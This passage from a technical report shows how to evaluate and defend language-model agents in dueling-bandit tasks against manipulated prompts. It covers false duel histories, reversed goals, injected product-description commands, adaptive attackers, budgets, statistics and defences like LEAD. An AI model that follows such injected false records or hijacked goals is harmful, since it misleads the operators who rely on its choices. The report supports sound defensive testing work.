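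The second honest run shows how much of this variation to expect without an attack. Suppose 12 per cent of choices differ between the two honest runs and 30 per cent differ between an honest run and the attacked one. The attack then accounts for roughly 18 of those 30 percentage points.

### What to measure

*Extra regret* is the regret that the attack adds:

Extra regret = average over all seeds of [ regret with the attack − regret without it ].

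The tester calculates extra regret from the true gaps and the operator's real goal. The honest regret should be reported beside it, because a player who picks random pairs without reading the prompt has no extra regret on average but a strong regret of about 981. Rabanser and colleagues' score for prompt robustness can mislead in the same way. It divides an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of one, so an agent that solves a tenth of the tasks either way gets a perfect score.

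The *share of flipped choices* is the percentage of rounds in which the agent picks a different pair because of the attack. A single early flip changes the history, which causes many later flips. To measure the attack's direct effect, the tester can take prompts from honest runs, insert the false information and ask the agent for one choice per prompt. Some flips may be scoring errors. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and traced much of their apparent sensitivity to software that rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. The tester in a dueling test should therefore score "5 and 3" and "3 and 5" as the same pair and count unreadable answers separately.

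The *time to recover* is the number of rounds between the attack and the agent's return to the best arm. The agent could count as having returned when, for example, arm 5 duels itself in 45 of 50 consecutive rounds. Xia and colleagues track how often the best arm takes part in duels and how often it duels itself, but only for honest prompts. GPT-4 Turbo rarely settles on one arm even with honest prompts, so an agent like it needs the looser criterion that arm 5 takes part in 45 of 50 duels. Because some runs never recover, an average would be misleading, and it is safer to report the median and the percentage of runs without recovery.

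Finally, the tester asks the agent to name one arm after the last round and checks whether it is the best one.

These measures can disagree. In an invented example, two agents have both settled on arm 5 by round 500 of a 2,000-round task, and an attacker then adds false defeats to the history. In every run, Agent A is misled and pairs arms 3 and 2 for 600 rounds before it returns to arm 5. Agent B ignores the false defeats in 80 per cent of runs, but in the other 20 per cent it switches to arm 3 and duels it against itself until the end.

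| Measure (invented data) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average extra strong regret | 290 | 129 |
| Extra strong regret in the worst run | 290 | 643 |
| Choices flipped after the attack | 40% | 20% |
| Median time to recover | 600 rounds | 0 rounds |
| Runs that never recover | 0% | 20% |
| Correct final choice | 100% | 80% |

Agent B looks better on average regret, flips and median recovery, while agent A looks better on everything else. A restaurant that serves a dish after every duel might prefer B, but a company that uses the duels to pick one supplier for the next five years should prefer A. B's bad runs keep adding regret, so A would also have lower average regret if the task lasted more than about 3,900 rounds.

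With several attacks, the tester has to combine the results. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives formulas for the average and the worst case. Let s(i, m) be 1 if the agent's final choice is correct on seed i under attack m, and 0 otherwise. With N seeds and M attacks,

average success = (1/NM) × sum over all i and m of s(i, m)

worst-case success = (1/N) × sum over all i of the smallest s(i, m).

An agent that falls for exactly one of five attacks on every seed has an average success rate of 80 per cent and a worst-case success rate of zero. The worst case is the better measure when an attacker can try all five attacks, while the average suits accidental errors. But random failures also lower the worst-case score. An agent that fails in 5 per cent of runs, regardless of the prompt, has only a 60 per cent chance of completing ten runs without a failure. Scoring ten runs without attacks in the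 same way shows how much random failures lower the score.

### Giving the baseline the same false information

Xia and colleagues plot IF2's regret beside GPT-4 Turbo's in their robustness test but don't say whether IF2 also received the false defeats. If it didn't, we can't tell from the comparison whether GPT-4 Turbo did worse because it reasoned badly or because it had worse data.

A fair test adds the false defeats to IF2's counts as well. The damage due to the model's own handling of the data is then

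(model's extra regret) − (classical algorithm's extra regret).

If a model always pairs arms 5 and 3 when the prompt is accurate, and arms 3 and 2 after ten false defeats per rival, its strong regret rises from 429 to 968, an increase of 539. If IF2 starts with arm 2 as the incumbent, the same false defeats delay arm 5's victory by 43 rotations and add about 75 to strong regret. Even careful use of the record would therefore have added some regret, but about 464 of the model's 539 comes from how the model used the record.

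The result depends on how readily the baseline discards arms, since IF2 with the looser δ of 0.4 would already have discarded the best arm. A tester should therefore use more than one classical algorithm, including one such as RUCB that can return to an arm it has stopped choosing.

The tester also has to translate the reversed goal for IF2, which can't read instructions, by swapping wins and losses in its counts. IF2 would then search for the worst arm, settle on arm 4 and do as badly as any model that follows the instruction. If IF2 is run without this change, a flat regret curve doesn't show that it chooses better than a language model, because it never received the instruction.

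Classical algorithms cannot serve as a baseline for attacks through product descriptions because they do not read text. People can serve as the baseline instead if they see the same pages as the agent, as they did in the simulated shop of Cherep and colleagues.

### Neutral names and valid instructions

An agent may choose well after an attack because it learned from the duels or because it already knew that one brand is good. Repeating the test with neutral codes in place of brand names, as in the semantic bandit, helps distinguish these explanations. Austin and colleagues also draw new codes for every run, so that no single code can favour an arm throughout the experiment.

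A test that only rewards resistance has an obvious loophole, because an agent that ignores every instruction will pass. The tester should therefore include some changes that the agent ought to follow. For example, the operator's own instructions might really ask for the worst arm, and a sound agent would then settle on arm 4. In the matching attack, the same sentence appears in an arm's description, where the agent should ignore it. The wording is identical and only the source differs. A simple score is

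percentage of valid changes followed − percentage of invalid changes followed.

An agent that obeys everything scores 100 − 100 = 0, and so does one that ignores everything. A perfect agent scores 100.

Some studies already include parts of this control. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asks models for the smaller of two items as well as the larger, which checks whether they can follow a reversed question. Cherep and colleagues describe some users as on a tight budget, which should make a shopping agent more sensitive to price.

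### Fixed and adaptive attackers

A fixed attack is a text or a set of false records that the tester writes before seeing how the agent behaves. Testing with fixed attacks takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but *AutoPI* (2026) points out that it measures robustness only against those attacks. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what he learns. *PIPETTE* (2026) names two senses in which researchers use "adaptive". An *iterative-adaptive* attacker tries an attack, sees the result and revises it, while a *defence-adaptive* attacker knows which defence the agent uses and designs the attack around it.

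Defences can fail much more often against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones, as Nasr and colleagues showed with their attacks on published defences. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small Qwen3 model. Some of the defences that did best against 420 fixed cases failed in up to half of the cases when the attacks adapted. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the two failure rates aren't directly comparable.

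However, a failed adaptive attack proves little. In *RAISED* (2026), software was supposed to improve its injections by trial and error, but against most combinations of model and defence it never had a first success to learn from. The paper doesn't count this as evidence of robustness, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

An adaptive attacker in the dueling test could vary the number of false defeats, the rivals they involve and the round in which they appear. The attacker should tune the attack on one set of seeds, and the tester should measure the result on another, because the best of many versions may owe its score to luck. Suppose the attacker tries 20 versions five times each, and each has a true success rate of 20 per cent. There is a 70 per cent chance that at least one will succeed in three or more of its five runs and so look much stronger than it is.

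### Stating the attack budget

The natural unit for an attacker's budget depends on where he gets in:

- words added to an option's description
- false records added to the history
- duels whose reported result he reverses.

These units aren't interchangeable. The forty false records in Xia and colleagues' test correspond to about 32 reversed duels but only one manipulation of the prompt, which is the unit in their theorem.

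The tester should also state what the attacker knows and what he can't change. *PIPETTE* specifies that a prompt-injection attacker can alter material the agent reads during the task, but not the operator's instructions, the user's request, the agent's past actions or the model itself. For a dueling task, the tester should also state whether the attacker knows the best arm and whether he sees each pair before the duel.

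The budget should also include the number of attempts. An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has a 23 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 79 per cent chance in thirty. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared the near-zero attack rates that AI developers publish and found that they measure different things. OpenAI's figure covers repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counts a challenge as broken if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds.

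Testing several budgets, such as 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 false defeats per rival, is more informative than testing one because it can show when the agent stops finding the best arm. For comparison, IF2 discards that arm at 44. A model that fails at 5 is fragile, but failure at 60 may only mean that the record was too misleading for anyone to use.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why this reference matters. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack works on a fragile agent and q₀ the chance that it works on a sound one. If the attack fails in all of n runs, the odds that the agent is fragile change by a factor of

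[ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ]ⁿ.

With q₁ = 0.2 and q₀ = 0.02, five runs without a failure cut the odds to 36 per cent of their earlier value, and 14 runs cut them to about 6 per cent. If the attack works 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of agent, the factor is exactly one and the odds don't change. A high success rate therefore doesn't make an attack a good test. The best attack budget is one at which only the careless method fails.

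### How many runs are enough?

If an attack makes the agent fail with probability p, the chance that n independent runs show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.2 and five runs this is 0.8⁵ = 0.33, so a third of such tests would miss the problem altogether. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is 14 runs for p = 0.2.

| True failure rate | Chance that five runs show no failure | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
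|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

The same formula shows what a clean result rules out. After n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit for the true failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that applies the formula to robots, gives limits of 13.9 per cent after 20 runs and 5.8 per cent after 50. The approximation 3/n works well for large samples, but for five runs it gives 60 per cent instead of 45. Larger samples can also mislead by chance. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a method that chose its steps at random completed none of 256 tasks, although its chance of completing each one was exactly 1 in 70. At those odds, 256 failures in a row happen about 2.5 per cent of the time.

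The usual error bars hide this uncertainty. They come from the standard error √( p(1 − p)/n ), where p is the observed failure rate, and this is zero when no run fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours the Wilson interval for yes-or-no results. With no failures, it extends up to z²/(n + z²), where z = 1.96. That is 43 per cent for five runs, close to the figure above. (The small difference arises because the methods divide the 5 per cent risk of error differently.)

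Longer runs don't make up for having few of them. Five runs of 2,000 rounds contain 10,000 choices, but an agent that gets stuck repeats the same mistake for hundreds of rounds, so choices within a run aren't independent. The *intraclass correlation* measures this dependence, and *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judging how consistent repeated runs are. If the correlation between choices in the same run is 0.5, the 10,000 choices carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

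Measuring extra regret takes more runs than detecting a failure. In the invented example, agent B's extra regret in each run is either 0 or 643, with a standard deviation of 257. With 60 seeds, the average of 129 has a margin of error of about ±65. With five seeds, a third of tests would show an extra regret of zero with a margin of error of zero.

Two agents are easier to compare when they run on the same seeds. McNemar's test uses only the seeds on which exactly one agent made the correct final choice. Agent A never fails in the example, so all these seeds favour A. Six of them are enough for a significant difference at the 5 per cent level, and collecting six takes about 30 seeds on average. Smaller differences take more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a model upgrade on its coding task takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling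 its agents apart takes between 39 and 113.

Testing a single attack with three runs of 2,000 rounds on each of 60 seeds takes 360,000 calls to the model, which helps to explain why Xia and colleagues ran each language model only five times. IF2 settles within 1,000 rounds even with ten false defeats per rival, so the task could be cut to 1,000 rounds, which would halve the number of calls. Asking for single choices from prepared histories takes far fewer calls, but it can't measure recovery.

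### What existing benchmarks cover

For attacks, the closest existing test is AgentDojo. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a catalogue of agent tests, it measures how often an agent completes its task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. But its standard attacks are fixed, and its tasks don't involve learning from repeated comparisons.

Rabanser and colleagues tested robustness to noisy prompts by rewording instructions, introducing tool faults and changing data formats. The 15 models they tested generally handled the technical faults well but differed widely in how they handled rewording. They deliberately left attacks out of the test.

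Cherep and colleagues test how adding a sentence to an option's text changes an agent's choice. They show each pair of products without the sentence, with it under one product, and with it under the other, which separates the sentence's effect from the products' own appeal. Ten sentences, 50 pairs and three conditions make 1,500 trials per model. Because each trial is a single purchase, the test can't measure whether an agent recovers afterwards.

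The bandit tests measure learning. For numeric rewards, BanditBench provides the baseline without false feedback, and the semantic bandit adds neutral labels and an algorithm that isn't given the names. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained attackers to corrupt feedback adaptively, but against a model built for that task. Xia and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the full protocol because it combines duels, regret, a false history and a reversed goal. It still lacks a baseline with the same false information, a valid change of goal, a range of budgets and enough runs to detect an occasional failure.

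## Can an algorithm around the model keep its choices stable?

GPT-4 Turbo was good at finding the best arm but had trouble settling on it, so Xia and colleagues divided the work between the language model and ordinary software. In LEAD (*LLM with Enhanced Algorithmic Dueling*), the model suggests arms, and the software counts duels to decide whether to keep them. A bad prompt can still lead to bad suggestions, but LEAD settles on a suggested arm only if the results of real duels support it.

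### Why the model shouldn't decide when to stop

A much simpler fix is to wait until the model first picks the same arm for both sides of a duel, then repeat that duel until the task ends. Xia and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo. It usually worked, but on Transitive-Hard it sometimes kept repeating an arm that wasn't the best.

The rule ends the search at the model's first self-duel, regardless of how much evidence the model had. Even after 50 honest duels in Transitive-Hard, arm 3 leads arm 5 more than one time in six. A standalone agent that duels arm 3 against itself because of such a record may still return to arm 5 later, but the rule prevents that.

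A manipulated prompt would do more damage. If the model obeyed the reversed goal, a single answer naming the worst arm twice would keep regret at its highest possible level for the rest of the task.

### How LEAD works

LEAD can use any dueling algorithm that explores first and then exploits. Xia and colleagues use IF2, the elimination method from the first section. The procedure has five steps:

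1. The model reads the prompt and proposes two of the remaining arms.
2. The two arms duel until one has clearly won or the match reaches a cap. The winner becomes the candidate.
3. The candidate plays a capped match against every other remaining arm.
4. If the candidate loses a match, LEAD stops relying on the suggestion and runs one round of IF2, which removes beaten arms. The model then proposes a new pair from those that are left.
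5. If the candidate survives every match, LEAD checks it against the same rivals at a stricter confidence level. A candidate that passes duels itself for the rest of the task, and one that fails drops out.

When a match reaches its cap undecided, the arm named first keeps its place. (The printed pseudocode has no exit from step 3 while the candidate keeps winning, so step 5 follows the description in the text.)

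This example uses Transitive-Easy with the settings that did best in the experiments, δ = 0.4 and at most 50 duels per match, and again assumes that every observed share equals its true value. The model makes a good suggestion, arms 5 and 3. Arm 5 beats arm 3 in 20 duels, then arm 2 in 13, arm 1 in 9 and arm 4 in 6. If the final check uses the same δ, it needs no further duels, and arm 5 duels itself from round 49 onwards. The search incurs a strong regret of about 13 and no weak regret.

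Now suppose that false defeats in the prompt have made arm 5 look worst, and the model proposes arms 3 and 2. Their match reaches the cap because they are so close in strength, and arm 3 stays because the model named it first. If arm 3 meets the others in numerical order, it beats arm 1 after 33 duels and arm 4 after 11, then loses to arm 5 after 20. IF2 then takes over and immediately drops arms 1, 3 and 4, which have each lost a match. Arm 5 needs 13 duels to eliminate arm 2. The whole search takes 127 rounds, with a strong regret of about 57 and a weak regret of about 20.

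Unlike a standalone agent, LEAD can't accept arm 3 until it has met arm 5, and the results of those duels are real.

A worse suggestion can do less harm, because mediocre arms of similar strength delay LEAD for longer. If a reversed goal leads the model to propose arm 4 twice, arm 4 loses to arm 1 after 33 duels, with a strong regret of about 25.

### What the theorems promise

Theorem 4.2 limits LEAD's regret whether or not the model is helpful. Let ε be the gap between the two best arms, and let T_LLM be the round from which every pair the model proposes includes the best arm. Up to constant factors and powers of log T,

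expected strong regret ≤ (K log T) / ε

expected weak regret ≤ min{ T_LLM + (K log K) / ε, (K log T) / ε }.

The expression with T_LLM applies when the model is useful. Before round T_LLM, LEAD's regret is at most a constant per round. Afterwards, the best arm should win its first match and take part in all the later ones, so weak regret stops growing unless that arm loses a match by chance. Such a loss has probability of order 1/(K log T), and the IF2 search that follows adds regret of about (K/ε) log T, so these losses add about 1/ε on average. An error at the stricter level has probability about 1/T and at worst causes regret in every round of the task, so it adds at most a constant on average.

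The factors that the bound leaves out matter here, because even one of them is larger than the ratio of log T to log K. The proof has log(K log T) where the theorem has log K. With five arms and 2,000 rounds, log(K log T) is 3.6 and log T is 7.6, so even a perfect model would only about halve this part of the bound.

The other expression, (K log T)/ε, has to hold even if the model is hostile. LEAD caps every match at

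(16/ε²) · log(K log T)

duels. A defeated suggestion triggers a round of IF2, which shortens the list the model can choose from, so a hostile model eventually runs out of bad arms to propose.

The proof undercounts the duels that these suggestions can add. It gives order K/ε, but the cap allows order 1/ε² in each match. LEAD plays the matches one after another, like the knockout tournament that IF2's rotation avoids, so two poor arms of similar strength can delay the whole search. In Transitive-Easy the cap is about 1,270 duels. At the confidence level that the theory sets for these matches, separating arms 3 and 2 would take about 1,030 duels and add about 500 in strong regret, compared with 356 for IF2's entire search in the earlier example.

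A safe bound would therefore need an extra term of order (K/ε²) log(K log T) for each suggestion that fails. This term hardly grows with T, so in a very long task a hostile model adds only a small share of the total possible regret. But in a task of 2,000 rounds, a single bad suggestion could take more than half the rounds.

Theorem 4.3 shows that LEAD can't simply skip the checks. Suppose an algorithm guarantees weak regret of at most T_LLM, however small T_LLM is. If the model is right from the start, the guarantee allows no weak regret, so the algorithm has to play every pair exactly as proposed, because any other duel might leave out the best arm. But if the model always proposed arms 3 and 2, the algorithm would never play arm 5, the best arm, and weak regret would rise by 0.214 per round to 429 by the end of the task.

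Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra term (K log K)/ε is nearly as small as possible. The proof shows that some extra term is unavoidable, but not how large it must be.

### Results with honest and manipulated prompts

Xia and colleagues tested LEAD with GPT-4 Turbo on Transitive-Easy, using caps of 50, 100 and 200 duels and δ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Regret was lowest with a cap of 50 and δ = 0.4. With these settings and an honest prompt, LEAD had lower strong regret than IF2 and two other classical algorithms, Self-Sparring and Double Thompson Sampling. At δ = 0.1, its strong regret was slightly higher than theirs. LEAD's weak regret was low, partly because the model's suggestions let IF2 start with the best arm as the incumbent.

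Much of LEAD's advantage over IF2 may come from δ rather than from the model, because IF2 used its usual strict δ of 1/50,000. The table shows strong regret in the worked example at both settings. The model proposes arms 5 and 3 to LEAD, and IF2 starts with arm 2.

| Method | δ = 0.4 | δ = 1/50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LEAD with a good suggestion | 13 | 150 |
| IF2 alone | 31 | 356 |

The good suggestion saves a little under 60 per cent at either setting, and the looser δ saves more than 90 per cent with or without a model. The paper doesn't include a run of IF2 at δ = 0.4, which would have separated the two effects. LEAD also appears to have been tuned on the same task the paper reports results for, while the other algorithms keep fixed settings.

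The worked example leaves out the risk of setting δ loosely. At δ = 0.4, four straight defeats decide a match. Arm 5 loses its first four duels with arm 3, and so the match, about once in 150 matches in Transitive-Easy and about once in 26 in Transitive-Hard. Nobody has tested LEAD in Transitive-Hard.

Xia and colleagues used δ = 1/50,000 for the false history and the reversed goal. Both LEAD and IF2 settled on the best arm within 2,000 rounds, and LEAD's strong regret stayed low and varied little between runs. With the false history, the IF2 phase spread duels evenly, which brought arm 5 back into the search. With the reversed goal, the model's weak suggestions could affect only a limited number of duels.

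The strict δ may have been essential in the false-history test. Xia and colleagues changed the history in the prompt but don't say whether LEAD's own counts included the false results. If they did, ten straight defeats would have eliminated arm 5 immediately at δ = 0.4, whereas elimination takes 44 at the strict value. LEAD's fastest results and its robustness result come from different settings of δ, and no published run shows both together.

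The paper doesn't give the cap for the robustness test either. If it was still 50 duels, the matches in the model's phase would hardly ever produce a winner. At the strict δ, even arm 5 would beat arm 4 in only about 6 per cent of such matches. The model's first-named arm would usually survive by default, and the result would depend almost entirely on the later checks.

These results cover one model on one easy task, with five runs per condition, which is too few to rule out frequent failures. They show that LEAD can use a language model while keeping most of IF2's protection. IF2 also did well under both attacks, as expected of an algorithm that takes no prompt, so the tests don't show that adding a language model makes the system more robust.

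The model also could not contribute much on honest prompts, because the arms were only numbered and its only evidence was the win counts, which IF2 also keeps. Xia and colleagues expect the model to find the best arm sooner when the prompt's text contains clues about preferences, but they leave that to future work. Such text would also let sellers try to influence the model's choices.

### What LEAD has to assume

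The formula for the cap depends on the gap between the two best arms, which an operator won't know before the search. Halving the estimate of the gap makes the cap four times as long. In Transitive-Hard, the correct gap gives a cap of about 18,900 duels, more than nine times the length of the task. The practical cap of 50 fits within the task, but the theorem doesn't cover it. With a cap this short, close matches often end undecided, and the order in which the model names the two arms then determines which becomes the candidate.

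Theorem 4.2 also assumes that the arms form a ranking with orderly gaps. Requiring a candidate to beat every remaining arm makes sense even when preferences are circular, because a Condorcet winner is an arm that beats all the others. But IF2's pruning depends on the ranking, and Xia and colleagues didn't test LEAD on circular preferences.

LEAD also needs uncorrupted duel results, since its checks would otherwise confirm the wrong arm. It can't use WIWR as its base algorithm, because the base algorithm must explore, eliminate arms and then commit. For future work, Xia and colleagues suggest combining LEAD with algorithms that keep exploring.

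LEAD resists a reversed goal by ignoring the goal in the prompt, so it also ignores a legitimate change of goal. The operator could avoid this by setting the goal in the software, where only she can change it, and filling in the prompt's goal from the same setting.

### Letting the model supply a starting guess

*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) covers more than 100 papers that combine language models with bandit algorithms. In many of these designs, the model never chooses an arm. It can, for example, provide a *prior*, an initial estimate that the bandit algorithm corrects with real results.

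*Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* (Alamdari, Cao and Wilson, 2024) used a language model to simulate users' preferences, then trained a contextual bandit on the simulated choices before using it with real users. This *warm start* cut early regret by 14 to 20 per cent compared with a *cold start*, in which the bandit has no prior training.

A warm start can also mislead the bandit, much as a false history does. In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how bad the simulated choices can be before they do harm. They used three surveys in which Americans chose between descriptions of vaccines, immigrants applying for admission, or holiday destinations. A language model simulated up to 10,000 such choices, and the researchers reversed a share of them. They then trained LinUCB, a version of UCB that predicts rewards from a weighted sum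 of features, on the altered choices and ran it on the real survey choices.

The table gives the percentage by which a warm start reduced regret compared with a cold start, for GPT-4o on the vaccine survey. Negative numbers mean the warm start increased regret.

| Simulated choices reversed | 1,000 simulated choices | 10,000 simulated choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8 | 11.5 |
| 30% | 4.2 | 7.5 |
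| 40% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −7.8 |
| 70% | −7.9 | −32.4 |

The warm start still helped with 30 per cent of the choices reversed, but it lost most of its benefit at 40 per cent and did harm at 50 per cent and above. As with reversed duels, an error rate of p multiplies the useful signal by 1 − 2p, so only a fifth remains at 40 per cent, and at 50 per cent the choices carry no information about preferences. The bandit still starts with high confidence in the estimates it learned from those choices, and data from real users has to correct them.

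More simulated data made a good prior slightly better and a bad one much worse. Bayley and colleagues explain this with a single quantity,

B₀ = √( (θ₀ − θ\*)ᵀ A₀ (θ₀ − θ\*) ).

Here θ₀ is the list of weights learned from simulated choices, θ\* is the list that fits real users, and A₀ records how much simulated evidence there is about each combination of features. An error therefore counts for more where there is more simulated data. In Bayley and colleagues' approximation, the part of B₀ that comes from reversed choices grows with p times the square root of the number of simulated choices. They show that a warm start has a better regret bound than a cold start if its B₀ is smaller than the cold start's error.

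They also replaced some choices with random ones and found this much less harmful than reversing them. Most of the difference is probably because, with two options, a random replacement matches the original choice half the time. Replacing 70 per cent of the choices therefore reverses only about 35 per cent, and reversing that many hadn't done harm either.

The thresholds come mainly from the vaccine survey, where warm starts worked best. On the other two surveys, no model reduced regret by more than 3.8 per cent, even with unaltered choices. Qwen 3's unaltered choices increased regret on the holiday survey by 1.4 to 2.5 per cent, though with 10,000 choices the margin of error was as large as the effect. Some other results on that survey improved when the researchers reversed more choices, which suggests differences of a few per cent are unreliable.

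On all three surveys, the smaller a model's estimated B₀, the more it reduced regret, and this held across all four models. But the estimate uses real users' choices, which an operator lacks at a cold start. A small pilot survey might be enough for a rough estimate. The operator would have to repeat the estimate after a model update, because an earlier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave clearly larger benefits than the one in the main experiments.

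Real errors may also harm the bandit more than these random reversals do. A model biased against one country's vaccines repeats the same mistake, and Bayley and colleagues acknowledge that their noise doesn't reproduce such patterns. Misleading examples were a problem before language models. In *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019), when all the initial examples were misleading, a bandit that ignored them did best.

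An operator can limit the harm by capping how much the prior counts. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) uses a language model to turn the text of online comments into Beta priors. A Beta prior acts like imaginary successes and failures added to an arm's record. If a similar prior in a dueling task could never count for more than four duels, it could add at most four imaginary defeats of arm 5 by arm 3. In Transitive-Easy, it would take about 10 real duels to cancel them, compared with 24 for the ten false defeats in the prompt.

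The algorithm can also adjust the weight as evidence comes in. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), a model predicts the rewards of the arms not chosen, and the algorithm gives these predictions more weight if earlier ones were reliable and less as real data accumulate. Some protection of this kind is needed, because a badly worded prompt raised regret above that of the plain bandit even when the model had relevant knowledge.

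### Letting the model predict results

A model can also stay involved throughout the task without choosing the arms itself. In *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked the model to predict each arm's reward from the history and used a classical rule to choose the arm. Their TS-LLM algorithm picks the arm with the highest predicted reward. It sets the model's temperature high at first, so that predictions vary and the agent explores, and lowers it as the task goes on.

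Their second method, RO-LLM, keeps the temperature at zero and explores through a formula. If an arm's predicted loss is d above the lowest prediction, the chance of picking it is

1 / (μ + γd),

where μ and γ are fixed numbers, and the arm with the lowest predicted loss gets the remaining probability.

Sun and colleagues tested these methods mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both methods consistently did better than asking the model directly to pick an arm. In tests with real text, asking directly worked about as well as TS-LLM when the arms had meaningful descriptions and much worse when they didn't. The numbered arms in Xia and colleagues' experiments have no meaningful descriptions.

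For duels, TS-LLM-DB prompts the model to estimate each arm's chance of beating each of several randomly drawn rivals, then picks the arm with the highest average as the first arm. The second is the arm with the highest estimated chance of beating the first. The first arm is also a candidate for second, so it duels itself if the model gives it an even chance against itself and gives every rival a lower chance. The agent could therefore settle on an arm without the model having to decide when to stop searching. The method had low regret in artificial dueling tasks, but Sun and colleagues counted only the first arm's regret, so their figures aren't comparable with strong or weak regret.

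Sun and colleagues didn't test manipulated prompts, but the methods' selection rules suggest how their responses would differ. RO-LLM never reduces an arm's chance of being chosen to zero. With μ = 5 and γ = 50, an arm whose predicted loss is 0.5 too high is still chosen about once in 30 rounds, so the model would keep receiving true results about it even after a false history. TS-LLM-DB has no such minimum. If the history makes arm 5 look weak against every other arm, the model may rate it too low for either place in the duel, and once the temperature has fallen, arm 5 is unlikely to be chosen by chance.

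These methods also need many predictions. With five arms and four sampled rivals for each, TS-LLM-DB makes 25 predictions per round, or 50,000 in a 2,000-round task. LEAD, as printed, gets one pair at a time from the model and then plays whole matches without calling the model again.

### When text embeddings are enough

Some tasks depend on the text of the options but don't require a language model to judge it. Software can convert a text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and an ordinary bandit algorithm can learn from those numbers. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with several language-model agents in *When Do We Need LLMs?* and proposed a two-step test for choosing between them.

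The operator first judges what the reward depends on. If it depends on understanding the text beyond its general similarity to other texts, a language model is probably worth using. If it depends on numerical relationships, a numerical bandit is usually enough. When the answer isn't clear, the operator runs LinUCB on embeddings of different lengths. If LinUCB's accuracy levels off near the language model's at a short or medium length, the language model isn't worth its cost.

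The table gives total regret on three artificial film-recommendation tasks, averaged over five runs. LLMP-Joint, one of Berdica and colleagues' own methods, prompts the model several times to predict the rewards of all the arms and adds a bonus for arms whose predicted rewards vary.

| Method | Reward from features of the text | Reward from a language model's score | Linear numerical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
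| LLMP-Joint | 2.6 | 35.6 | 65.7 |
| Language model picks the arm | 11.5 | 36.0 | 190.0 |
| LinUCB | 10.2 | 43.2 | 36.6 |
| Random choice | 27.6 | 130.4 | 256.2 |

LLMP-Joint had a clear advantage only when the reward came from features of the text. In the middle column, its lead over LinUCB is about as large as the variation between runs, and a language model set the rewards, which may favour an agent that uses one. LinUCB did best when the reward was linear.

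On real text, numerical bandits often did as well as the language models or better. One task was to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, many of them very similar. LinUCB learned more slowly from longer embeddings, of up to 768 numbers, but reached higher final accuracy with them. The language models were small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, so a current large model might do better. The test allows for this because the operator compares LinUCB with whichever model she would otherwise use, but she has to run that model at least once to measure its accuracy.

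Berdica and colleagues tested accuracy and cost, not attacks. A command hidden in a product description can't redirect LinUCB, which receives the text only as an embedding (a list of numbers) and has no instructions to override. A bonus based on how much the model's predictions vary gives less protection, because a false claim may lead the model to return the same wrong number every time. A seller can still influence LinUCB by copying the wording of popular products. The product's embedding will then be close to theirs, and LinUCB will rate it as highly as theirs until enough real results have lowered the estimate.
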